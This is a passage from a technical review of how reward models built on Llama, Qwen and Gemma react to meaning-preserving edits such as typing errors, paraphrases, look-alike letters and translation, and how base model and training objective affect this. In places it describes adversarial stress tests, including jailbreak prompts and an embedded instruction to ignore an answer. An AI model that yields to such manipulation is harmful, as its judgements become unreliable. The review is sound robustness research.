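Both parents degrade significantly on all three edits, but none of the three descendants degrades on any. Each descendant shares its parent's base model, so the difference must come from later training. The descendants were all trained to predict ratings on several attributes, while their parents were trained only on preferences. The developers changed both the data and the objective, so the new data could matter as much as the new objective.

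The protection does not extend to safety. When a harmless prompt sounds alarming, adding a username or web link lowers URM-LLaMa-3's confidence in the helpful answer, with an effect size of about 0.9, among the largest of the 26 models.

The test is limited because it counts only falls in confidence as failures. FsfairX passes all ten tests on harmful prompts even though several edits change its scores a great deal. Adding a username, for example, raises its confidence in refusals of harmful prompts (effect size −0.89) and lowers its confidence in helpful answers to harmless ones (0.87), but only the second change counts as a failure. The edit seems to make the model favour refusals in general.

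### How far to trust the counts

The effect size at which an edit counts as a failure differs between models. Skywork's Gemma model has effect sizes between 0.17 and 0.20 on four edits in RM-Bench chat, none of them significant, while Skywork's Llama v0.2 fails one edit with an effect size of 0.170. The correction for multiple tests is probably the reason. Under the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg rule, a p-value of 0.02 is significant if five of the other nine are below 0.03, but not if the other nine are all large. A borderline result is therefore more likely to count as a failure for a model that already has many clear failures. With a fixed cut-off of 0.17, the Gemma model would go from zero chat failures to four, and the counts for the other seven models in the table of counts would not change.

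The number of pairs also affects which results are significant. On RewardBench's chat pairs, effect sizes of about 0.11 are significant, which suggests a larger sample than in RM-Bench chat. *Reward Auditor* concludes that RewardBench exposes more weaknesses, but part of the increase may occur because the test can detect smaller effects there.

Some entries look like copying errors. In the maths results, eight of ArmoRM's ten effect sizes are identical on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Four of Qwen3-8B's ten are identical to three decimal places in the two chat tests. These matches are very unlikely to be coincidence, so the results for these two models deserve little weight until somebody repeats the tests.

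A significant fall in confidence can also leave most rankings unchanged. In RM-Bench chat, a web link lowers the confidence of GRM-Llama3-8B with an effect size of 0.26. If the differences were normally distributed, confidence would fall on about 60% of pairs and rise on 40%. When Wu's team added a link to RewardBench pairs, the same model's accuracy did not change. Conversely, URM-LLaMa-3.1 passes all five prompt-edit tests in RM-Bench chat, but its accuracy halves in reWordBench when the chosen answer appears above the prompt.

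*Reward Auditor* compares the two measures across its 26 models. Their rank correlation ranges from −0.50 to 0.67, depending on the edit and the subject. Anyone claiming that one reward model is more robust than another therefore needs to name the edit, the subject and the measure.

### The shortage of Qwen models

Only one of the 26 models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, is a trained classifier built on Qwen. Twelve trained classifiers are built on Llama-3.x, and they fail between two and eight edits in RM-Bench chat, so we couldn't infer anything about Qwen-based classifiers from a single result in that range.

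The other two Qwen entries are chat models that the study prompted to act as judges. In RM-Bench chat, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fails two edits and Qwen3-8B fails five, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted the same way, fails three. These counts are not comparable with the classifiers' counts because only the judges were instructed to ignore style, formatting, language and length, which covers most of what the answer edits change. Despite this instruction, Qwen2.5-72B's confidence fell when the answers gained headings and lists (effect size 0.31) or appeared in another language (0.23).

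### Whether the edits preserve meaning

An accuracy drop is a fault only if the better answer is still better after the edit. Replacing letters with look-alikes meets this condition most clearly, since a reader cannot see the change. But the model receives different tokens, and accuracy falls to between 51% and 63% in all six classifiers in the first table. Since the drop occurs in all six, it probably has more to do with how language models process text than with any one training recipe.

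Wu and colleagues say that their naturalistic edits may not preserve meaning perfectly. For three of them, including the conversion to speech, they required a similarity score of at least 0.7 from a separate language model, but in their example "Dolphin and shark" still became "Dolphin in Shark". The typing-error edits change one character in 30% or 50% of words, depending on the version, which is far more errors than most people make.

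In the cipher tests, a model that cannot decode the prompt has to rank two answers without knowing the question, so its drop in accuracy reflects an inability to decode as much as instability. The printed template for one of the two ciphers also gives a shift of 13 letters, when the real shift is two. When a prompt contains the chosen answer with an instruction to ignore it, a judge might reasonably mark down a reply that repeats that answer word for word.

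*Reward Auditor* has a more serious problem, because the edits in two of its published examples change the facts. In one, the original solution correctly gives the 23rd of a month as a Tuesday, but the lengthened version gives Wednesday. In the other, the original answer calls a Danish pork dish "roast beef", and the synonym edit corrects the mistake. If the corrected answer was the rejected one in its pair, a good reward model should become less confident that the other answer is better. Two examples are too few to show how common such errors are, but synonym substitution is one of the two edits that appeared to do the most harm.

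Rewriting can also improve a weak answer without changing any facts. On RewardBench's chat pairs, longer versions reduce URM-LLaMa-3.1's confidence with an effect size of 0.42, while on RM-Bench they raise it slightly. Expanding both answers in a RewardBench chat pair may give the weaker one detail it lacked and so narrow the actual gap in quality.

Translation raises a similar difficulty. Someone who asks a question in English and gets two answers in Chinese may find both nearly useless, and a fair judge could be less sure which is better. Testing only the ranking, as Wu's team do, avoids part of this problem, but testing confidence does not. The failures on usernames and web links are better evidence of a fault than the more numerous failures on translation, because a random string after the prompt gives no reason to judge either answer differently.

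### Edits that should lower the score

A stable model must still react when an edit makes an answer wrong. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, two process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution instead of the whole answer. Although the models come from different developers, both start from Qwen2.5 (the Skywork model's full name is Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B), so any difference between them must come from later training.

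The team used GPT-4o to edit solutions to maths problems. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average change.

| Edit | Should the score fall? | Skywork | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | No | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| More words | No | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Fewer words | No | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Solution paired with an unrelated question | Yes | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Numbers in the question changed | Yes | −0.45 | −0.85 |
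| False assumption added to a step | Yes | −0.15 | −0.78 |

Rewording barely changes either model's scores. The data filtering may make this effect look slightly smaller than it is, because the team manually reviewed only the edits that changed a score by more than 0.5 and removed the faulty ones.

The results for mismatched questions are contradictory. According to the study's text, Skywork's model reliably penalises a solution to a different problem, with most scores falling by about 0.8, while Qwen's model mostly does not. Yet the average score falls more for Qwen's model. Its scores also change sharply when only the numbers in the question change, which could not happen if it ignored the question. The claim that the two models have opposite weaknesses is therefore unreliable.

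Even consistent figures would be hard to compare, because Tiwari and colleagues used the score of the last step for Skywork and the lowest score of any step for Qwen, in keeping with how each model was trained. One low-scoring step can therefore give a whole solution a low score under Qwen's rule, but under Skywork's only if it is the last step.

A better design applies both kinds of edit to the same answers and compares the changes in score within each model, so that differences in scale between models do not matter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, using CARB, a benchmark of questions about ten cultures. They took 100 answers from each of its Arabic, Chinese and Spanish parts. One edit changed the cultural content, which should alter the score. Three others, which should not alter it, removed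 the name of the culture, changed the language or rephrased the sentence.

Four of the five classifiers tested reacted more to surface changes than to changes in content. The exception was the classifier most accurate on CARB. Among five generative models, the two with the highest CARB scores reacted mainly to content. These results link stability to accuracy on the same kind of question, but the study ranks models by CARB score without separating them by base model, so it does not show how Llama and Qwen compare.

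## Experiments that keep the training data and change the base model

Released reward models differ in so many ways that comparing their scores does not show the effect of the base model alone. Three research teams therefore trained reward models from several base models on the same data. They found that the base model affects a reward model's accuracy and which values its scores favour. None of the teams reworded or misspelled the test items, so their results are only indirect evidence about robustness.

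### Forty chat models and one small dataset

For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Kian Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They trained each chat model on HelpSteer2, Nvidia's small set of human judgements, once on the ratings with a regression objective and once on the preferences with the Bradley-Terry objective. They searched for the best learning rate for each model separately, to avoid favouring one model family over another. Each regression model predicts five ratings, but RewardBench needs one score, so the team combined the ratings using the weights that ranked the most validation pairs correctly.

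The table gives RewardBench scores for the instruction-tuned models that matter most here.

| Base model | Parameters (billions) | Regression | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 | 67.8 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 | 78.0 | 69.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 77.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1 | 80.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.0 | 84.3 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 83.2 | 68.7 |
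| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 | 88.1 | 72.3 |

The study sorts the models into three size groups and reports that the best model in each group beat Llama-3.x by 3% to 14%. These figures match differences in percentage points; relative to Llama's scores, the gains would be 4% to 26%. The largest gain, 14 points, comes from comparing a Gemma model with a Llama model less than half its size. The fairest size comparison is between the two 3-billion-parameter models, where Qwen2.5 leads by 3.1 points with regression and 13.6 with Bradley-Terry.

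Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 beat the Llama models of similar size throughout the table, but this result applies to particular generations rather than whole model families. With regression, the 7-billion-parameter models from Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 score 75.2, 81.0 and 86.5, and Llama-3.1-8B falls between the last two. With Bradley-Terry, Llama-3.1-8B beats Llama-3-8B by 7.8 points, which is more than Qwen2.5-7B's lead over Llama-3.1-8B. With regression, Llama-3-8B scores higher than Llama-3.1-8B. Ahrabian's team noticed much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry and reported a single score for each model, so another training run might produce different gaps.

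Much of the advantage of Qwen and Gemma with regression comes from the Reasoning category, where Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.7, Qwen2.5-7B 90.7 and Gemma-2-9B 94.3. Qwen and Gemma show no advantage over the best Llama model in Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench closest to a robustness test, where the worse answer often reads well. Llama-3-8B has the highest Chat Hard score of all 40 models with regression (75.4, against 74.1 for Gemma), and Llama-3.1-8B has the highest with Bradley-Terry (62.1, against 61.8 for Qwen). These leads could be luck, because Chat Hard has only 456 pairs, which gives a standard error of about two points.

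The dataset also matters more than these differences between base models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 68.7 when trained with Bradley-Terry on HelpSteer2, while the Skywork team got 92.5 from the same checkpoint with about 82,000 pairs. The teams' training settings differed, but the 24-point gap is much larger than any between the leading 7-to-9-billion-parameter models. Differences between model families after training on a small dataset may shrink with a larger one.

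### The RewardBench 2 training grid

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with the Bradley-Terry objective, varying the base model, the data, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. They trained each model on the Skywork 80K pairs, the Tulu preference mix (270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o), or both. The Tulu mix comes from Tulu 3, a project in which Ai2 post-trained Llama-3.1 models and released a checkpoint after each stage. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a pretrained model to imitate good answers.

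The table shows the best average score on RewardBench 2 for each combination.

| Base model | Tulu mix | Skywork 80K | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

Malik's team concluded that Llama-3.1-Instruct models make strong bases. With either dataset alone, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model leads Qwen by about six points. Training on both datasets raised Qwen's score by 8.8 points over its better single-dataset result and Llama's by only 2.3, which put Qwen half a point ahead. A developer who had tested only one dataset would have wrongly expected Llama to lead with both.

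Each figure comes from whichever of several runs scored highest on RewardBench 2, so a base model with more runs had more chances of a lucky result. The team did most of its tuning on Tulu 3 8B SFT, but that model still scored below Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all three datasets, so extra tuning cannot explain the gap.

The almost equal averages on the combined data hide large differences between domains.

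| RewardBench 2 domain | Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Maths | 183 | 61.7 | 71.6 |
| Safety | 450 | 89.6 | 79.8 |
| Focus (answering the question asked) | 495 | 90.7 | 81.4 |
| Ties (several correct answers) | 102 | 76.4 | 87.6 |

Qwen's half-point lead depends on Ties, the smallest domain. Without Ties, Llama would lead by 1.8 points. Qwen is more consistently strong in maths, where it beats the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all three datasets. It also beats the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 71.6 to 69.9, but that is a difference of three answers out of 183 and could easily be chance.

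### Why the two studies favour different families

Both studies trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so a different choice of models cannot explain their disagreement. Neither can the training objective, because Malik's team used Bradley-Terry throughout, and Ahrabian's team found Qwen ahead by 7.4 points when it used Bradley-Terry too.

RewardBench and RewardBench 2 weight subjects differently. Reasoning, where Qwen does well, makes up a quarter of the RewardBench score. In RewardBench 2, maths makes up a sixth of the score and code has no domain of its own, while Safety and Focus, where Llama does better, together make up a third.

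Weighting cannot be the whole explanation, because the families also change places on safety alone. On RewardBench's safety pairs, Qwen leads by 8.6 points after Bradley-Terry training on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench 2's safety prompts, Llama leads by 8 to 10 points with each of the three datasets. Either the two safety tests measure different things or the families learn differently from different data. Skywork 80K contains several thousand pairs made for safety, while HelpSteer2 mainly covers general helpfulness. Tuning may also contribute, since Ahrabian's team searched for a learning rate for every model, while Malik's team searched mainly on a Tulu checkpoint. Running the same trained models on both benchmarks would separate the effect of the test from the effect of the training.

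### Checkpoints of one lineage

The two studies also compared several checkpoints derived from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. After SFT, Ai2 trained Tulu 3 with DPO and then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

| Starting checkpoint | RewardBench: regression on HelpSteer2 | RewardBench: Bradley-Terry on HelpSteer2 | RewardBench 2: Bradley-Terry on Tulu mix and Skywork |
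|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9 | – | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.2 | 68.7 | 72.8 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 84.2 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 81.6 | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| Final Tulu 3 | 80.2 | 58.8 | 68.7 |

A post-trained model is a considerably better starting point than a pretrained one. In the regression runs, starting from Tulu's SFT checkpoint instead of the pretrained model adds 11.3 points, mostly from gains on Safety (64.7 to 84.9) and Chat Hard (53.7 to 70.8). Chat barely changes because even the pretrained model scores 93.9 there.

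The evidence on the later training stages is mixed. Ahrabian's team report that training after SFT does harm, and their scores fall four points from the SFT checkpoint to the final model. Reasoning falls from 85.8 to 78.5, although the last stage of Tulu's training includes maths. On RewardBench 2, the average rises slightly after SFT, and only some domains get worse, such as Safety (89.8 to 86.4). Whether Meta's or Ai2's post-training scores better also depends on the experiment. Ai2's SFT checkpoint scores one point higher than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the first column and more than four points lower in the other two.

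Reward models built on different checkpoints from the same family differ as much as those from different families. On the combined data, models from the Llama-3.1-8B lineage score from 64.9 to 72.8, while the best Llama and Qwen models are half a point apart. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B scores 68.2, which is 3.3 points ahead of the pretrained Llama model. Instruction tuning nearly closes that gap, adding 7.9 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen. A claim that Llama or Qwen makes a better reward model therefore means little unless it names the checkpoint.

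### Values that survive preference training

A reward model might inherit more than accuracy from its base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Brian Christian and colleagues looked for inherited preferences between words. They mainly compared Llama with Gemma and covered Qwen only in an exploratory appendix.

The first experiment used ten released reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" On average, the ten highest-scoring words from a Gemma-based model included five about communion, such as "love", and none about agency, such as "freedom". For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency. Across 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing, the differences between the families were medium-sized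 (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations).

The team then looked for the same preferences in the language models themselves. Let *p* be the probability that Gemma gives to a word as its answer, and *q* the probability that Llama gives to it. The plain log-ratio, log q − log p, has a drawback, because it can be enormous for nonsense that neither model would ever write. The team therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

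score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

If Gemma answers "love" with probability 0.4 and Llama with probability 0.1, the score is −0.35. For a nonsense token with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹, the log-ratio is 6.9, but the weighted score is nearly zero. "Freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairings of seven Llama 3 models with three Gemma 2 models. The pretrained versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B showed the same difference between agency and communion words, so instruction tuning did not create it.

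Christian's team tested whether training on preference data removes the difference. They trained reward models from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B with identical settings, using either the 77,000 pairs of Skywork v0.2 or samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

On the Skywork data, the gap was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. It narrowed over the next few checkpoints, and the rankings settled about a third of the way through the run, but a gap remained. The amount of data mattered much more than its source. The team estimate that offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 pairs or more. Many released models had less data, including those trained on Skywork 80K alone.

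More training data may not always remove the base model's influence. The team also examined GRM models built on Llama and Gemma, which their developers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and still found a large gap between the two. GRM's training penalty preserves the network's ability to write text. It could also preserve the base model's preferences, but nobody has tested this explanation separately.

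The appendix adds Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The reward model built on it favours communion words even more than Gemma's does, and on the Skywork data the preference seems to grow during training. The gap between Qwen and Llama remained after 106,000 pairs. This is direct evidence of a lasting difference between reward models from the two families, although it comes from one Qwen checkpoint and the training curves use a single question.

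Two features limit how far the experiment applies. The team used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Training all the weights, as many developers do, might remove more of the base model's preferences. The answers were also single words, and neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer to the question. A model that prefers one of them may still be stable when the question is misspelled. The experiment makes it more plausible that other traits survive preference training, but researchers would have to measure sensitivity to edits directly.

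Malik's team found that reward models also inherit a slight preference for their base model's own writing. The team collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank them. Each group ranked answers from its own base model or lineage higher than the other groups did, whichever preference data the team had used. This could affect perturbation tests that use a language model for rewriting, such as reWordBench, which uses Llama-3-70B for its paraphrases. If a test rewrites both answers in a pair, any bonus for Llama-like wording should largely cancel out, but a test that rewrites only one could favour one model family.

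### How a base model could affect robustness

A reward model keeps its base model's tokeniser, which divides text into tokens. A typing error can turn one common token into several rare ones, and where the text splits depends on the tokeniser's vocabulary. Tokenisation could also matter for numbers. Llama 3 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Adding a 9 at the front gives 912, 345 and 67, which changes every token. Qwen's tokeniser makes each digit a token, so the same edit adds one token and leaves the others unchanged. Vocabularies also differ in how many tokens they need for a word in languages such as Thai or Arabic.

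All of this is conjecture for reward models. A tokeniser comes with its pretrained model, so comparing released checkpoints cannot separate its effect from that of pretraining. The closest evidence is about language models. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares two small Qwen2.5 models with four versions of GPT-2 when the text contains typing errors. The early layers reacted more strongly in Qwen, but the later layers followed broadly similar trends. A reward model computes its score from the last layer, so a difference that fades before that layer might not affect the ranking. In reWordBench, replacing letters with look-alikes sharply lowered the accuracy of classifiers from the Llama, Gemma and InternLM families, which suggests that none of their tokenisers gives much protection against that edit.

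If a base model's pretraining mix included more misspelled forum posts or more languages, a reward model built on it might score such text more consistently. Studies of reward models support only part of this idea. Christian's team traced a difference in values to the pretrained models, and Malik's team found that Qwen's strength in maths carries over to reward models built on it.

Ahrabian's team tried to estimate the mix of data each base model was trained on by measuring the probability it assigned to a million documents from five sources, including code, books and Wikipedia. Adding these estimates to a formula that predicts RewardBench scores cut its average error from 3.2 to 1.7 points. With only 40 models, some of that improvement may be overfitting, and a high probability can also mean that a model is good at predicting text in general. Leaving aside models with identical estimates,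 Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 had the most similar ones, yet reward models built on their 7-billion-parameter versions scored 11 points apart. The estimated mix therefore leaves much of the variation unexplained, and nobody has linked it to results on edited text.

**The post-training stage.** Instruction tuning exposes a model to many phrasings of the same request, which could make it less sensitive to wording. This stage's effect on the accuracy of reward models is well tested, as the Tulu comparison shows, but its effect on their stability is not. *LANTERN* (2026) found that instruction-tuned language models withstood edits to test questions better than pretrained versions. Among the pretrained families it tested, Llama models fluctuated most, with an average accuracy drop of about 4%. However, preference training changes the network again, so a reward model may lose this stability or gain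 it from another source.

Comparisons of chat models don't show that either model family is generally steadier. *Brittlebench* (2026) edited prompts without changing their meaning and tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama-3.3-70B. Across all the edits, Qwen lost 20.8 points and Llama lost 21.3 on a programming test. On a school maths test, Qwen lost 23.6 points and Llama gained 1.4. Before the edits, Qwen scored only 65% on the maths test and Llama 54%, which is surprisingly low for models of this size. Part of the difference may therefore come from how the test extracts the final answer, and the models also differ in size.

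### The nearest direct tests

The missing experiment would train several checkpoints from each family on the same pairs, then compare their rankings before and after an edit. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses much of this design. It trains reward models from several language models on the same data and tests them on paraphrased answers and answers in French and Spanish. But it compares types of reward model and doesn't draw conclusions about model families.

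*One Bias After Another* comes closer to comparing Llama with Qwen. It tests a matched pair of 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one built on Llama-3.1 and one on Qwen3. It also tests Ai2's reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shows how much two models from the same Llama release can differ. The tests add length or hedging to the correct answer, change the order of the question's options, or have the user suggest a wrong answer.

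| Test | Skywork, Llama | Skywork, Qwen | Ai2, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop when the correct maths solution becomes longer | 7.5 points | 13.9 points | 25.0 points |
| Accuracy drop when the correct answer begins with "I'm not entirely sure" | 27.1 points | 23.1 points | 22.6 points |
| Accuracy gap between listing the correct option first and last, school maths | 24.3 points | 7.5 points | 18.2 points |
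| The same gap on BigBench, a collection of varied tasks | 0.0 points | 9.5 points | 7.4 points |
| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | 31% | 24% | 58% |

Neither family is more robust on every test. Skywork's Llama model is more robust to longer solutions, while its Qwen model is more robust to hedging and wrong suggestions. The order of the options affects the Llama model more in school maths and the Qwen model more on BigBench. The two Llama-based models differ from each other far more than the two Skywork models do on length and wrong suggestions, so for these two, training after the base model seems to matter more than the model family.

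Skywork's Qwen model loses more accuracy than its Llama model on longer solutions but remains more accurate, at 71.0% versus 67.7%. The length and hedging tests change only the correct answer, so they measure bias against long or cautious answers more than general instability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the maths solutions and their longer versions, which could matter if reward models give higher scores to text in their own base model's style. That effect is probably small, because in a separate test the average correlation between a reward and how closely the text resembled a particular language model's writing was only about 0.1 for both Skywork models.

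These tests don't include typing errors, paraphrases or stray web links. Researchers could test for their effects on matched models without training new ones, because Christian's team published the checkpoints from their controlled Llama and Gemma runs.

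## Experiments that keep the base model and change the objective

A developer who has picked a Llama or Qwen checkpoint can still choose the loss used to train it as a reward model. Researchers have replaced the Bradley-Terry objective, added penalties to it, and created extra training pairs that have a separate loss. Nearly all measured accuracy on unedited answers. Only two of the teams below tested their new models on reworded or misspelled text, and their main results are for a Llama-3 model and a Gemma 2 model.

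### Bradley-Terry against regression

Released regression and Bradley-Terry models usually differ in training data, so comparing their scores reveals little about the effect of the objective. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia avoided this problem by collecting ratings and preferences for the same HelpSteer2 answers. Annotators rated each answer, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not call a tie. After the team dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed, 6,766 remained for training. Converting the ratings into preferences would have been cheaper, but Bradley-Terry models trained on converted ratings did comparatively poorly in early tests.

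Every model in the comparison starts from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Besides the plain Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(m), the team tried two versions that use the strength of the preference, k, which runs from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better):

margin version: −log σ(m − k)

scaled version: −k · log σ(m)

The margin version of the loss requires a wider gap between the scores of two responses when annotators saw a bigger difference between them. The scaled version gives such a pair up to three times the weight. For a pair with a score gap of 1.5 and a preference strength of 3, the plain loss is 0.20, the margin loss is 1.70 and the scaled loss is 0.60.

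| Objective | RewardBench | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five ratings | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin version | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled version | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch score 0.3 points apart, less than the standard error of either score. Wang's team concluded that the choice of objective matters less than whether the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. The model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't use preference strength, scores 1.5 points below the regression model.

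On Chat Hard, the plain loss scores 3.9 points lower, a difference of about 18 pairs. This fits the pattern in *Reward Auditor*, where models trained on ratings resisted prompt edits better than the preference-trained models they were built from. But it is weak evidence, because Wang's team did not edit any text. A test with edited text would have to adjust for scale, since the regression models' scores stay roughly between 0 and 4, while the team's final model has scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

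The near tie may not hold for smaller models, since regression did far better than Bradley-Terry for the models from Ahrabian's study compared earlier.

A third option is to train a classifier that looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it is the preferred one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback over five runs. The study used another reward model to judge quality, so it shows how well each objective recovers that model's judgements, not people's.

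### Modified losses on Gemma-2-27B

In 2024, Liu and colleagues at Skywork tried several losses that treat the margin differently and reported that plain Bradley-Terry consistently did best. In 2025, Liu and colleagues compared released reward models built on Gemma-2-27B and found that none of the variants with modified losses beat the plain Skywork model on average.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average of seven benchmarks |
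|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (plain) | 94.3 | 67.6 | 71.2 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 95.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 65.9 | 65.0 |

The paper limits this claim to one model series and does not extend it to all modifications. Even within the series, the evidence is weak. The LDL model is only 0.2 points behind on average and leads on three of the seven benchmarks, including RM-Bench, the closest of the seven to a robustness test. QRM-Gemma's poor results may come from the software fault suggested earlier. The table therefore gives developers little reason to expect a higher average from a new loss, but it doesn't show that a new loss cannot improve robustness.

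### GRM: preserving the ability to write

The scoring layer of a new reward model starts with random weights. Early in training, errors passed back through this random layer can distort features that the network learned in pretraining, and the model may then do worse on unfamiliar text. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* tries to prevent this distortion. Its method, GRM, keeps the next-token layer beside the scoring layer. Both layers read the same hidden states, and the loss is

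(1 − α) · Bradley-Terry loss + α · text loss

The most reliable of three text losses was

−log σ(β · log π(y | x))

where π(y | x) is the probability of writing the chosen answer y to prompt x and β is a constant. The probability of a whole answer is so small that this is almost the same as −β · log π(y | x), the usual loss for imitating an answer. The hidden states must therefore remain useful for writing good answers as well as for scoring them.

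The GRM paper motivates the text loss with a hypothetical setup in which the reward model is trained against a policy optimized for high reward and kept close to its starting point. In that derivation, the reward function determines the policy. In GRM itself, the next-token layer has its own weights, so the derivation motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works.

GRM's developers reported these RewardBench scores. The Gemma and Mistral figures are for the version with a linear scoring layer.

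| Base model | Training pairs | Plain | GRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 40,000 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.5 | 3.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40,000 | 68.2 | 78.3 | 10.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.5 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | about 700,000 | 84.7 | 87.0 | 2.3 |

The gain shrinks as the training data grow. Llama-3 has the smallest gain and also the most data, so the table cannot show whether the penalty works less well on Llama. Most of Llama's gain comes from Reasoning, which rises from 86.4 to 92.3. Chat Hard rises by 2.7 points, or about 12 pairs, which could be chance.

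Keeping the pretrained features fixed does not work well either. With 400,000 training pairs and every layer below the scoring layer frozen, Gemma-2B-it reached 63.8% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with 72.1% for ordinary training and 73.2% for GRM.

Later tests give little sign that GRM protects a model against edits. In reWordBench, Wu and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter GRM model from 90% to 76%, much like the fall from 91% to 75% for Skywork's Llama model. Across four jailbreak prompts, the same GRM model stayed between 89% and 96%, while the 8-billion-parameter GRM model fell to between 39% and 58%. Neither the penalty nor the Llama base explains this gap, since the two GRM models share both.

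Three GRM models failed six or seven of the ten chat edits in *Reward Auditor*, while FsfairX, which lacks GRM's penalty, failed five. GRM doesn't stand out on RM-Bench either, where Liu and colleagues list two GRM models built on Llama-3 8B at 70.3 and 69.9, and FsfairX at 70.5. GRM's developers designed it for unfamiliar questions and answers, and success on those evidently doesn't guarantee success on small changes to familiar ones.

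### Penalising different scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues put stability into the loss directly. They took an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3 8B and trained it on the HelpSteer2 ratings, after Llama-3-70B-Instruct had written a paraphrase ỹ of each answer y. For an answer with rating s, the loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

with α set to 10. The first term is ordinary regression, and the second grows when the answer and its paraphrase get different scores. The team paraphrased only the answers because paraphrasing prompts had worked less well in early trials.

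To check whether the extra text alone would help, they trained a second model that treats each paraphrase as one more example with the same rating:

(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)²

Suppose an answer has a rating of 4, and the model scores it 3.6 and its paraphrase 3.0. The loss with the penalty is 0.16 + 3.60 = 3.76, and the loss with paraphrases as training data is 0.16 + 1.00 = 1.16. If both texts scored 3.0, the first loss would fall to 1.00 and the second would rise to 2.00. The penalty thus favours equal scores even when they are less accurate.

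The table shows accuracy on original and edited pairs, with the accuracy drop in brackets.

| Category | Standard training | Paraphrases as data | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 (15.3) | 93.0 → 80.8 (12.2) | 90.5 → 82.6 (7.9) |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 (16.6) | 67.5 → 54.6 (12.9) | 66.4 → 57.7 (8.7) |
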